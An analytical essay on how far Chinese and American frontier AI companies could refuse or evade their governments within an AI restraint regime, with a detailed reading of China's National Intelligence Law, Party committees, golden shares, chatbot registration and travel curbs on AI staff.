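# The independence of Chinese and American AI companies from their home states

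## What would make an AI company independent of its home state?

An AI company's home state is the country whose government has legal authority over its headquarters, leaders and main assets. The company is independent of that state to the extent that it can keep to its own decisions when the government wants different ones. Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI models have either the United States or China as their home state. Their independence now matters in practice because several proposals for slowing or limiting AI depend on promises by companies as well as by governments.

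Suppose that two rival AI companies, one in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco, promise each other not to train a model for attacking power grids, and each lets the other's inspectors in. Two years later, relations between the countries worsen, and an official in each capital decides that the country needs such a model. Whether the companies keep their promises then depends on whether their managers can refuse the official, and on what happens to them if they do. Each company needs to know this about the other in advance, because a promise from a company that will do whatever its government says is only as reliable as a promise from that government.

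A similar problem arose in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Their home state did not follow. President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering, though its spokesman may have been responding more to Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead than to the slowdown itself. Governments also change their minds, and by November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an accord favouring outside evaluators inside AI companies (Amodei, *We Must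 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

Under the plan that started the episode, American companies would take part directly, but Chinese companies only through their government. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: each company admits outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei conceded that some coordination among the American companies is "legally challenging" and needs government support, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Earlier, in the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 people at leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort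 to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. It is therefore unclear how much even the American companies can promise on their own authority.

### Restraint between anarchy and concentrated power

In a restraint system, several holders of power limit what each may do and can check whether the others comply. A party to the system signs its own commitments and answers for them. Arms control shows that a company can be subject to such a system without being a party to it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched a privately run plant in Utah. Only the two governments signed the treaty and answered for the commitments in it.

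Republican security theory, as the political scientist Daniel Deudney calls it in *Bounding Power* (2007), explains why people might want such an arrangement rather than a single strong authority. The name comes from the long tradition of writing about republics. The theory's main claim is that security requires avoiding both anarchy, where no authority stands above the actors and any of them may attack, and hierarchy, where order comes from subordination and whoever is on top may oppress the rest. Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", an order that rests on mutual restraints. His earlier article, *The Philadelphian system*, offers the American Union between 1787 and 1861 as a historical example, and argues that a theory of security must deal with despotism at home as well as war from abroad. The example is an awkward one because the members of that union went to war with one another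 in 1861.

In Deudney's theory, technology changes how widely violence must be restrained. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, explains that material circumstances, such as a mountain range or the absence of advanced weapons, can restrain violence, and that people have to construct restraints where these are missing. As weapons reach further, the natural barriers stop working and the constructed restraints have to cover a larger area. Deudney concludes that the nuclear age requires a mutually restraining form of world government. Inoguchi doubts that the book explains how to get there without the violence and rigid hierarchy that the theory is meant to prevent. He also objects that Deudney builds on a Western tradition and plays down similar thought elsewhere, which is a limitation when one of the two home states is China.

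Deudney's theory is chiefly about states. The case for extending it to AI companies starts from the claim that they hold the capability. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He calls the laboratories geopolitical actors "in their own right". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues in republican terms that the companies have an "uncontrolled capacity for interference" in other people's lives, and that the people affected have no practical way to contest it. On this argument, companies belong in a restraint system because their power needs limits.

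Another argument for including companies is that they can limit the state. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a democracy that centralises its AI infrastructure gives up pluralism, its main advantage over an authoritarian rival, which cannot copy it without losing control. Neither argument supports leaving companies unchecked. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed rules for it, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* warns against "private sovereignty" over national defence, since nobody elected the companies. A theory of mutual restraint has to allow for a company being both a useful check on its government and a danger that the government ought to check.

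### The capacity to refuse and the capacity to evade

Independence therefore covers two separate abilities. A company has the capacity to refuse if it can keep a commitment that its home state wants broken, and the capacity to evade if it can break a commitment that the state wants kept.

In a hypothetical case of refusal, a ministry in Beijing instructs an AI company to train a model that the company has promised its foreign rivals in writing not to train. The board refuses and tells the other signatories about the instruction. A year later, the same people still run the company and no one has trained the model.

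In a hypothetical case of evasion, the United States has signed a treaty that caps the computing power used in any one training run. The chief executive of a company in California fears falling behind, so she splits a large run among data centres in three countries, rents them through subsidiaries and reports each part as a separate small project. Her government wants companies to obey the cap and believes they do.

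The other parties to a restraint system have good reason to value a company's ability to refuse its government, because a powerful state's promise is hard to believe on its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to trample them, concludes that in the hardest scenario a credible commitment "seems challenging", though perhaps feasible with much policy effort and technical progress. If a company can refuse, a government that wants to break its promise must first overcome the company's objection, and the dispute may warn the other parties. Evasion makes the promise less reliable, because even an honest government cannot deliver what it promised, and an inspector who trusts the government's figures will be wrong.

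Some rough arithmetic makes the trade clearer. Let *p* be the chance that the home state wants a promise broken in a given year, and *r* the chance that the company then holds out. Let *q* be the chance that the company wants to break a promise its government wants kept, and *e* the chance that it gets away with it. The yearly risk of a breach is then about

*p*(1 − *r*) + *qe*.

The risk is *p* for a perfectly obedient company, where *r* and *e* are both zero, and *q* for a company wholly beyond its government's reach, where both are one. Full independence therefore replaces the risk of a bad government with the risk of a bad company, which is an improvement only if the company is less likely to cheat. Suppose, as a made-up example, that *p* and *q* are both 10 per cent. Full independence would then leave the risk unchanged, but a company that resists its government four times in five and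 succeeds in only one in ten attempts to cheat would lower it to 3 per cent. A restraint system benefits from this specific kind of independence, in which companies can refuse their government but cannot evade oversight.

It may be hard to make a company better able to resist improper orders without also making it better able to hide improper projects, because cash reserves, data centres abroad and good lawyers help with both. The main difference is that a refusal does most good when others hear of it, whereas evasion depends on secrecy. Inspection can therefore reduce evasion without weakening refusal, which is one reason Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees.

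The capacity to refuse is also narrower than a general right to disobey, because it covers only commitments the company has already made, perhaps with its government's consent. This partly addresses the worry about private sovereignty, but an elected government may have good reasons to abandon an old promise, and a company that blocks it is not accountable to voters.

### The companies, on paper and in practice

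Eight companies matter most to the comparison. Five have China as their home state:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund and became known for capable, cheap models that anyone can download.
- Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot.
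- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.

The other three are American:

- Anthropic, a public benefit corporation in San Francisco, makes Claude.
- OpenAI, also in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT.
- Google makes the Gemini models through its laboratory Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

Formal independence depends on who owns a company's shares, who may vote them, and what the law permits the government to demand. By ownership, Chinese and American AI companies look more alike than one might expect, and the Chinese ones do not look like government departments. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with backing from Tencent, another Chinese technology group. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis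 on a Chinese business site, describes Z.ai as a listed company in Hong Kong seeking a second listing on the mainland, and puts Moonshot's fundraising for the year at about $7.5 billion. But the same analysis finds a large difference in revenue, with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together at about $2 billion annualised, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that depends on its next funding round has less room to offend anyone who can stop it, including a government.

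A company's independence from its home state shows in what happens when the two disagree, and there are not many such cases. Long periods of agreement are poor evidence either way, because an obedient company behaves the same as a free one that happens to agree with its government. Share ownership is also an unreliable measure, since a state can choose the chairman of a company in which it owns no shares, or own many shares and leave the managers alone. Segal judges that the interests of Chinese companies and the state do not always coincide, but that the ruling Communist Party is plainly in command. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel caution against treating the relationship purely as a struggle for control, because states and AI companies can also add to each other's power.

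### Four observable signs

Outsiders rarely see a quarrel from the inside, but they can look for four things.

1. *Who decides whether a model goes on release?* Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, set a useful standard here. They ask who can actually stop a system, as opposed to recommending a stop or requesting a delay. If an official's approval is necessary before release, the company does not have the last word. This sign may become harder to read as the models grow more dangerous. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* observes that once a company classes its own models as high-risk and restricts access to them, its internal rules begin to resemble those of a state.

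2. *Who chooses the managers?* A government that can remove a chief executive seldom needs to issue an order. The managers will usually have worked out what it wants.

3. *Can the company refuse in public?* Anthropic did so in early 2026, when it rejected contract language from the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, as Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, recounts. A public refusal informs the other parties to an agreement, and the response reveals the price of refusing.

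4. *Can a court rule against the government, and will the government obey?* The answer affects how to read every other law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, would mean one thing where a judge could narrow an official's demand and another where no judge would try.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that a stop authority that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The same is true of a company's capacity to refuse its home state's demands. A founder's statement that he would never hand over a model is weak evidence until someone has demanded the model, and a company's silence can mean that it is content, that it is afraid, or that it has settled privately.

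All four signs also concern refusal, and are little help in detecting evasion. Evidence of evasion has to come from inspections, computing records and insiders willing to talk. A company could choose its own managers, defy a president and win in court, and still be running a training project it promised the world not to run.

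## What does China's National Intelligence Law require of a company?

Foreign governments often cite China's National Intelligence Law as proof that a Chinese company could not refuse an order to spy. The law gives intelligence officers broad grounds for demanding help and gives companies very little basis for objecting. It is less clear about what happens to a company that refuses. Some lawyers doubt that the wording matters much, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party.

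The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a briefing from Sweden's national centre on China, describes it as the first public regulation of Chinese intelligence work. The version now in force dates from April 2018. It still has 32 articles, and its main powers, as summarized in China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)*, match those in the original.

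### The articles that matter to a company

The table follows the text of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017).

| Article | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and keep secret what they know of it. | What counts as intelligence work, and as support |
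| 8 | Intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. | Which interests outweigh a request, and who decides |
| 14 | Intelligence agencies may require "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. | Who judges what is necessary |
| 16 | Officers with approval and credentials may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files, materials and articles. | Whether software counts, and whose approval an officer needs |
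| 17 | Officers may requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, but must return them and pay for any loss. | How great the need must be |
| 27 | Anyone may report an agency or officer for exceeding or abusing their powers. The authority that receives the report must investigate and reply, and nobody may retaliate. | Which authority that is, and whether a complaint suspends the request |
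| 28 | A person who obstructs intelligence work faces discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the act is a crime. | Whether declining to help is obstruction |

The law never defines "intelligence" or "intelligence work" (Tanner, 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). Article 2 does list the purposes of the work, which include informing major national decisions and protecting state power, territorial integrity, people's well-being and "other important national interests". It is hard to think of an advanced AI model that would be irrelevant to all of these purposes.

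The law does not define "organisation" either. A May 2017 draft named enterprises, alongside state organs, the armed forces, political parties and social organisations. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese law enforcement, saw the removal of "enterprises" as a concession, but doubted that it would help companies much, since officers could still approach their staff as individuals. Carlsson thinks instead that the drafters chose a word with no exceptions. Her reading seems better, because a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense.

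Under Article 5, the request can come from state security agencies, police intelligence or military intelligence. Military intelligence belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and only the Central Military Commission directs it, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*. A company with a complaint about a PLA officer may therefore have no civilian superior to take it to.

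### A request to an AI company

In a hypothetical case, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, visits an AI company in Hangzhou with three requests. She wants a foreign engineer's conversations with the company's chatbot. She wants a copy of an unreleased model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough computers run the model. And she wants the company to train a model for attacking power grids, which it has promised its foreign rivals not to do.

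The conversations are the easiest for the officer to get. Article 14 supports the demand, and Article 16 lets her examine or take the records if she has approval and the right credentials. The company might ask what the engineer has to do with Chinese security, because Article 11 directs the agencies towards foreign-backed acts that endanger the country. But the officer could reply that Article 2 covers nearly every national interest. The words "in accordance with the law" thus let the company check her approval and credentials, but give it little basis for questioning why she wants the records.

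Article 14 also supports the request for the weights. Article 16 applies less clearly, because its list of "files, materials and articles" does not mention software. Article 17 suits a data centre better than a model, because it assumes that the state will return what it takes, and a copied model cannot usefully be returned. The company could plead its lawful interests under Article 8. It could also cite Article 19, which forbids officers to disclose trade secrets, but that article restricts what officers do with a secret after they have it. If the company loses money by helping, Article 25 provides for compensation.

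The officer's only legal basis for the third request, to build a new weapon, is the general wording of Articles 7 and 14. A lawyer for the company could argue that assisting intelligence work means helping with something the agency is already doing, which would not include building a new weapon for it. The text does not settle the point. The officer could instead offer the company a contract, because Article 12 allows the agencies to form cooperative relations with organisations and entrust work to them.

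If the company thinks that she has overstepped, it can complain under Article 27. A rough English version of the law translates this as a right to "report or sue", but the second Chinese verb, *konggao*, means to lodge an accusation, and the rest of the article describes an investigation by whichever authority receives it. Tanner thinks companies may be able to complain only to the intelligence agencies themselves, and he found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or filing a lawsuit. While the complaint is pending, the company must either hand over the weights or risk a charge of obstruction.

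Article 28 sets no fine for companies, and its penalty of 15 days in detention can apply only to individuals. The managers and engineers who turn an intelligence officer away face that risk, so the company's ability to refuse depends heavily on how much danger they will accept.

The secrecy clause may matter as much to a restraint system as the duty to help. Article 7 obliges the company to keep the officer's visit secret if the visit counts as intelligence work, and Article 29 allows up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution, for leaking state secrets connected with that work. Managers who refused to train the grid-attack model could not safely tell the foreign companies that anyone had asked. They would keep the promise by refusing, but the other parties would get no warning that the Chinese government wanted them to break it.

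### Other laws the officer could use

An officer who only wants existing data can use more specific laws. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. Unlike the National Intelligence Law, it sets a specific penalty for refusal: a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $70,000) for the organisation and smaller fines for the people responsible. A company raising billions of dollars could easily pay that, so if it obeys, it presumably fears something other than the fine.

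The Counter-Espionage Law is stricter, but it requires a connection with espionage. Its 2014 version required organisations and individuals to provide information truthfully in an investigation, which they "must not refuse" to do. The 2023 revision keeps this duty. Rules issued in 2017, quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, went further and treated refusal to give legally required assistance as an intention to obstruct. The 2023 revision also made the connection with espionage easier to find. The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include the theft or illegal provision of any document, data, material or article related to national security. If the foreign engineer had asked the chatbot about Chinese missile components, the officer could probably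 call her request an espionage inquiry.

The 2016 Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to cooperate with the police and the state security agencies. Tanner warned that companies could face heavier burdens if officials used it together with the National Intelligence Law. The Cybersecurity Law's latest amendments, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), add language about state support for AI and keep the duty to cooperate. None of these statutes plainly covers an order to train a new model, but "technical support" is vague enough that an officer might try to justify one on that basis.

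These laws also apply to foreign-owned companies. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that the laws may compel Chinese employees of US companies in China to help with intelligence work.

Enforcement shows some signs of becoming more orderly. *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign companies by the large Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, describes rules on how state security agencies must enforce the Counter-Espionage Law. It presents them as a shift from regulating only substance to regulating procedure as well. Such rules would help a company spot an officer acting without authority, but would be less useful against one who is properly authorised.

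### Is the duty defensive, and can a company decline?

Tanner's main claim in 2017 was that the new law moved companies' duties from "defence" to "offence". Organisations already had to prevent and stop spying against China under the Counter-Espionage Law, and Articles 7 and 14 of the new law covered helping with China's own intelligence-gathering. The wording supports him, since neither article mentions a foreign spy or any other threat. But the shift was smaller than "defence" to "offence" suggests. Tanner noted that earlier laws already contained the powers of entry and inspection. The National Security Law of 2015, as summarised by China Justice Observer, already required organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and military bodies. The 2017 law mainly added an express power for intelligence agencies to demand that help.

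Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued the opposite in a newspaper article that The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) quotes and attacks. He wrote that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work must be defensive. Article 11 gives him some support because it focuses on foreign-backed threats. But the law never uses the word "defensive", Article 10 provides for intelligence work "at home and abroad", and Article 2 includes informing national decisions as part of that work. Gu also concedes that citizens are obliged to help, which is what worries foreign governments most. *U.S. shall stop accusing China's National Intelligence Law*, a reply from the state broadcaster CGTN, quotes a lawyer who calls the American complaints hypocritical after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. He may be right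 about the United States, but US conduct doesn't affect what Article 7 requires.

The fullest defence is a 37-page opinion by the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, which Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, gave American regulators in 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put its main claims to other lawyers. Zhong Lun argued that no law empowers officials to demand a backdoor, a hidden way into a network. That is narrowly correct, but Article 14 names no particular kind of help, so the fact that it does not mention backdoors proves little. Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" for this reason. Zhong Lun also relied on Article 8, which protects lawful interests. Wang Congwei, a partner at another Beijing firm, told Yang that Huawei could not refuse, because several security laws oblige companies to cooperate.

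The opinion's origins are also a reason for some caution. *Lawfare by proxy*, published by the Czech China-research project Sinopsis, reports that one of the opinion's two authors was a member of the Communist Party, and that lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment or prison. Party membership does not make a legal argument wrong, but a Beijing lawyer who had reached the opposite conclusion could hardly have sent it to Washington. Huawei also publicised a review by the London law firm Clifford Chance, which carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

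Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School who founded the website China Law Translate, made a more careful version of the sceptical case in 2024. He argued that Article 7 creates a duty but no clear means of enforcing it, and that it may not require a company to collect intelligence at all. Both points have a basis in the text. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct intelligence work, which ordinarily means more than failing to help, and Article 7 refers to supporting work that someone else does. If Daum is right, the Hangzhou company would have to let the officer see its records but could decline to start recording the engineer's conversations for her.

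The 2017 rules on counter-espionage could support either side. An official could borrow their definition and treat refusal as obstruction under the National Intelligence Law too. A company could reply that the drafters were able to equate refusal with obstruction when they wanted to, and that no published rule does so for the intelligence law. An unpublished rule could exist, however, since Tanner expected that officials might keep any detailed rules for internal circulation.

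Foreign regulators have been able to act without settling what the law requires. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, barred the use of certain federal subsidies for Huawei equipment. It found that the intelligence law was broad enough to let officials compel espionage, and added that the risk would justify its decision even if a more benign reading were possible. This is a reasonable way to choose a supplier, but it is weaker evidence of what Chinese law means, because the FCC is part of a rival state's government and had the views of that government's security agencies to consider.

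Whether the duty applies to a company's operations abroad is also disputed. Zhong Lun argues that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and staff are outside the law's territorial reach. The FCC replied that Article 7 has no geographical limit. It also cited Article 11 for the agencies' power to work overseas, but the wording is in Article 10 and describes where the agencies may operate, not whom they may command. Carlsson thinks the law can cover a whole Chinese corporate group. She adds that an agency could, more simply, instruct the parent company in China, which would then instruct the subsidiary. Zhong Lun's argument would therefore give little protection to an AI company whose data centre is in Singapore but is controlled by people living in Hangzhou.

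### Does the wording bind the Communist Party?

Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, thinks the debate over legal articles starts from a mistake. The blog post *Huawei* (2019) quotes his reply to Zhong Lun, in which he calls China "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power". He argues that officials can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecuting it. He adds that Zhong Lun considered only what the central government may demand and left out provincial and local governments.

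His claim is about Chinese courts and politics, so the text of the law cannot confirm or refute it. The evidence on the courts mostly supports him. The FCC order quotes China's then chief justice, Zhou Qiang, telling judges to resist the Western idea of "judicial independence", and notes that judges must support the Communist Party's leadership to qualify for the job. An expert Huawei relied on conceded that his view was purely legal and did not consider political realities. In U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*, Clarke adds that Chinese courts try to minimise social disruption and treat the law as secondary when it conflicts with that goal. Ruling for a company that sued the Ministry of State Security would cause that kind of disruption.

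Clarke's colleague Jacques deLisle, of the University of Pennsylvania, largely supported Huawei's position. *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (Horsley, 2019) gives a less sweeping account of the system than Clarke's. It describes a dual arrangement in which an increasingly sophisticated body of law protects most people most of the time, while the authorities deal outside the law with anyone they consider a danger to the party-state. On that account, an AI company could expect a fair hearing over an unpaid bill. Its position would be much worse if it refused an intelligence request and an official described the refusal as a threat to national security, which an official could easily do from the start.

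If Clarke or Horsley is right, outsiders can learn less from the National Intelligence Law than both its critics and its defenders assume. A narrow reading of Article 7 would not protect a company that the party was determined to use, and repealing the article, or exempting AI companies from it, would not make those companies' promises much more reliable. Sinopsis argues that the law attracts so much attention because foreign officials find it easier to point to a written clause than to explain how the Chinese political system works or to publish classified evidence of actual incidents.

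### Known cases

Little is publicly known about how Chinese agencies use the law against companies, and no published case appears to show an agency invoking Article 7 or 14 against an AI company. Huawei said in 2018 that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work. Yang found no public example of a company refusing a Chinese request for data, except by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm, who asked not to be named, told her there was "no such case in China" and no way to bring one to court. Zhong Lun's spokesman thought the lack of precedent was normal because such cases are rare.

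The better-documented incidents predate 2017. A Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo, an American company, handed over information about his emails. Schneier's *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance* reproduces an older story told by Wan, a former technology executive. Wan said that when Huawei was still a small start-up, state intelligence told his company that it was sending some people over and that he could treat them "like regular employees". He said other technology companies in Beijing had received the same request. This is one man's recollection, but it fits Carlsson's conclusion that the 2017 law confirmed an existing practice.

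The Strategist points to a more recent allegation. Huawei was the main supplier of computer systems to the African Union's headquarters. According to the French newspaper Le Monde, data was stolen from the headquarters over five years. Most of that period preceded the law, and the allegation does not establish that anyone gave Huawei an order.

Because there are no cases under the law, no Chinese AI company can point to an occasion when it refused an intelligence agency and stayed in business. That is the evidence a foreign company would most want before relying on a Chinese company's promise. The absence of cases does not show that AI companies hand over whatever the state wants. It also does not show that the agencies seldom ask, because a company that receives a request must by law keep it secret.

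## How else does the Chinese state direct AI companies, and can they resist?

Chinese officials outside the intelligence services can also put pressure on an AI company. They can appoint a director to its board, refuse to register its chatbot, stop its founder from travelling or cancel the sale of the business. These powers leave more public evidence than intelligence requests do, because the government often announces that it has used them. Several Chinese technology companies have clashed openly with regulators since 2020, which shows that they have interests of their own, but none of them resisted for long once the central government insisted.

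### Why share ownership says little about control

The law professors Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that the Chinese state has less control over the companies it owns, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. Their best evidence about state-owned companies is the response to an order in March 2010, when the agency that manages the central government's companies told 78 of them to stop investing in property because it was not their main business. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had obeyed, and many had bought more property. The agency also planned to move about two dozen smaller companies into a single holding company, but they resisted, and a year after its launch the holding company had acquired only one of them.

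Private companies have sometimes had less room to resist. Regulators often summon managers to what they call an interview and tell them what the government wants. In 2010 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, interviewed the main cooking-oil producers three times because it was worried about food prices. The NDRC could legally set the prices of only a few products, and cooking oil was not one of them. It still told the producers to freeze their prices for four months, and they did.

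Du Shuanghua, who owned a private steel company in Shandong province, resisted harder when the provincial government wanted a state-owned rival to take it over. He moved 30 per cent of the company's assets into a business listed in Hong Kong. The rival still acquired 67 per cent of his company in 2009. Du's political connections were in the neighbouring province of Hebei, and Milhaupt and Zheng suspect that this made his company an easier target.

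One explanation for the pattern is capture, meaning that companies gain special advantages by aligning themselves with political leaders' goals. Staying close to officials brings loans, licences and protection from competitors, so companies that keep their distance risk being left behind. Of the 100 largest private companies in China, 95 had a founder or controlling owner who was or had been a member of a party-state body, such as a people's congress, as did eight of the ten largest internet companies. These seats carry little power, but they signal loyalty and bring their holders into contact with regulators and state banks. A well-connected company may also use these contacts to shape the policies it later obeys.

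Milhaupt and Zheng admit that much of their evidence is circumstantial. It also predates today's AI companies and comes mostly from industries such as steel and food, where the government may tolerate more disobedience than it would over national security. Their argument still challenges the view that Chinese AI companies are arms of the state, because the most blatant disobedience they found was by companies the state owned outright. If central agencies could not get their own companies out of the property market, a Chinese government that signed an AI treaty might also have trouble making every company comply.

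### Communist Party committees

The Communist Party's constitution requires any workplace with at least three Party members to form a Party organisation, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide what the organisation needs for its activities. Nearly every large technology company has enough members. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major business decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, the committee has no formal vote on the board, and its official duties are to carry out the Party's policies, see that the company obeys the law and look after relations with staff.

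A Communist Party committee in a private company gets most of its influence from its members' other jobs. If the committee's secretary is also a vice-president, an official can raise a request with the secretary as a Party matter, and the secretary can take it to the other executives, without either of them having to cite a statute. Party members also answer to the Party's disciplinary bodies, which can investigate and punish them outside the courts.

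ByteDance set up its Party committee in 2017. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered the company to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos. The founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised the next day. To repair relations, he promised to strengthen Party work in the company, including the committee, and to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

Outsiders can seldom tell how much a Communist Party committee affects an AI laboratory's decisions, and some committees may do little more than organise study sessions. But a committee makes it more likely that officials will hear early about a plan to refuse them, which makes refusing harder. It also makes it harder for the laboratory to hide a project from the government, which would help other countries if the government had promised them that no such project existed.

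### Golden shares and state funds

A golden share is a small state shareholding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. One of the three was a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The new shareholder gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, an official with a background in online propaganda. In January 2023 another investor linked to the CAC took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou.

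One director in three cannot outvote the others, but he can read the board's papers, and his colleagues know that he has ties to the regulator that licenses their products. Both subsidiaries are in the media business, where the government is mainly interested in what people read and watch. ByteDance has said that Chinese media licensing requires the share and that the share does not affect the group's business abroad. That may be true of formal powers, since a stake in a media subsidiary gives the government no vote on decisions about a model that another part of the group trains. The government would have to use its other powers to influence those decisions.

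State investment funds buy larger stakes, usually without special rights of this kind. Z.ai is the clearest example among the leading AI companies. In March 2025 investors controlled by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan (some $250 million) into it, and two Shanghai state investors followed with 1 billion yuan in July. Z.ai has since listed in Hong Kong and taken in new shareholders, so the cities' percentages have probably fallen. The central government's semiconductor fund also helped set up a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) fund to invest in AI in January 2025.

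A fund can influence a company by attaching conditions to its money and by deciding whether to invest again. A city that invests through a fund often wants the company to open an office and create jobs there, which has little to do with what the company's models can do. A fund has more influence if the company cannot easily raise money elsewhere. DeepSeek had more freedom while its founder's hedge fund financed it, but it is giving up some of that freedom as it takes outside money.

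The state can also finance a company without owning any of it, so a list of the company's shareholders may not show that it depends on state money. Milhaupt and Zheng mention that the private carmaker Geely received $141 million in subsidies in 2011, more than half of its net profit.

### Permission to offer a model to the public

Since August 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and similar services with the CAC to offer them to the public in mainland China, if the services could influence public opinion. Companies must carry out a security assessment first. Under technical guidance from February 2024, they should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model declines at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer. Many of the risks on the official list are political, such as content that undermines state power. The CAC had registered 302 services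 by the end of 2024.

After registration, the CAC can still order a company to withdraw a product, and it does not need a court's approval to do so (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*).

The company in Hangzhou has more freedom over what it trains. The 2023 rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. If the company agreed to build a model for attacking power grids, it would not have to register the model with the CAC, so the register would not help a foreign inspector find it.

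### Travel approval for AI staff

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun to require some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The report, reprinted by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said officials had picked founders, researchers and executives for their importance to the country and not just for their rank or employer. State-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but it was unusual for the government to extend such limits to private companies. Some AI engineers had already had to report their travel plans.

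Under new rules that took effect on 15 September, the Chinese authorities can stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens have broken export controls or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens who return to China after committing illegal acts abroad that harm national security can be banned from leaving for six months to three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Shen Yu-chung, a Taiwanese official responsible for policy on China, said that the rules "legalize" border controls that previously had no legal basis. His government is in conflict with China's, but the timing fits his description, since the approval system was operating months before the rules took effect.

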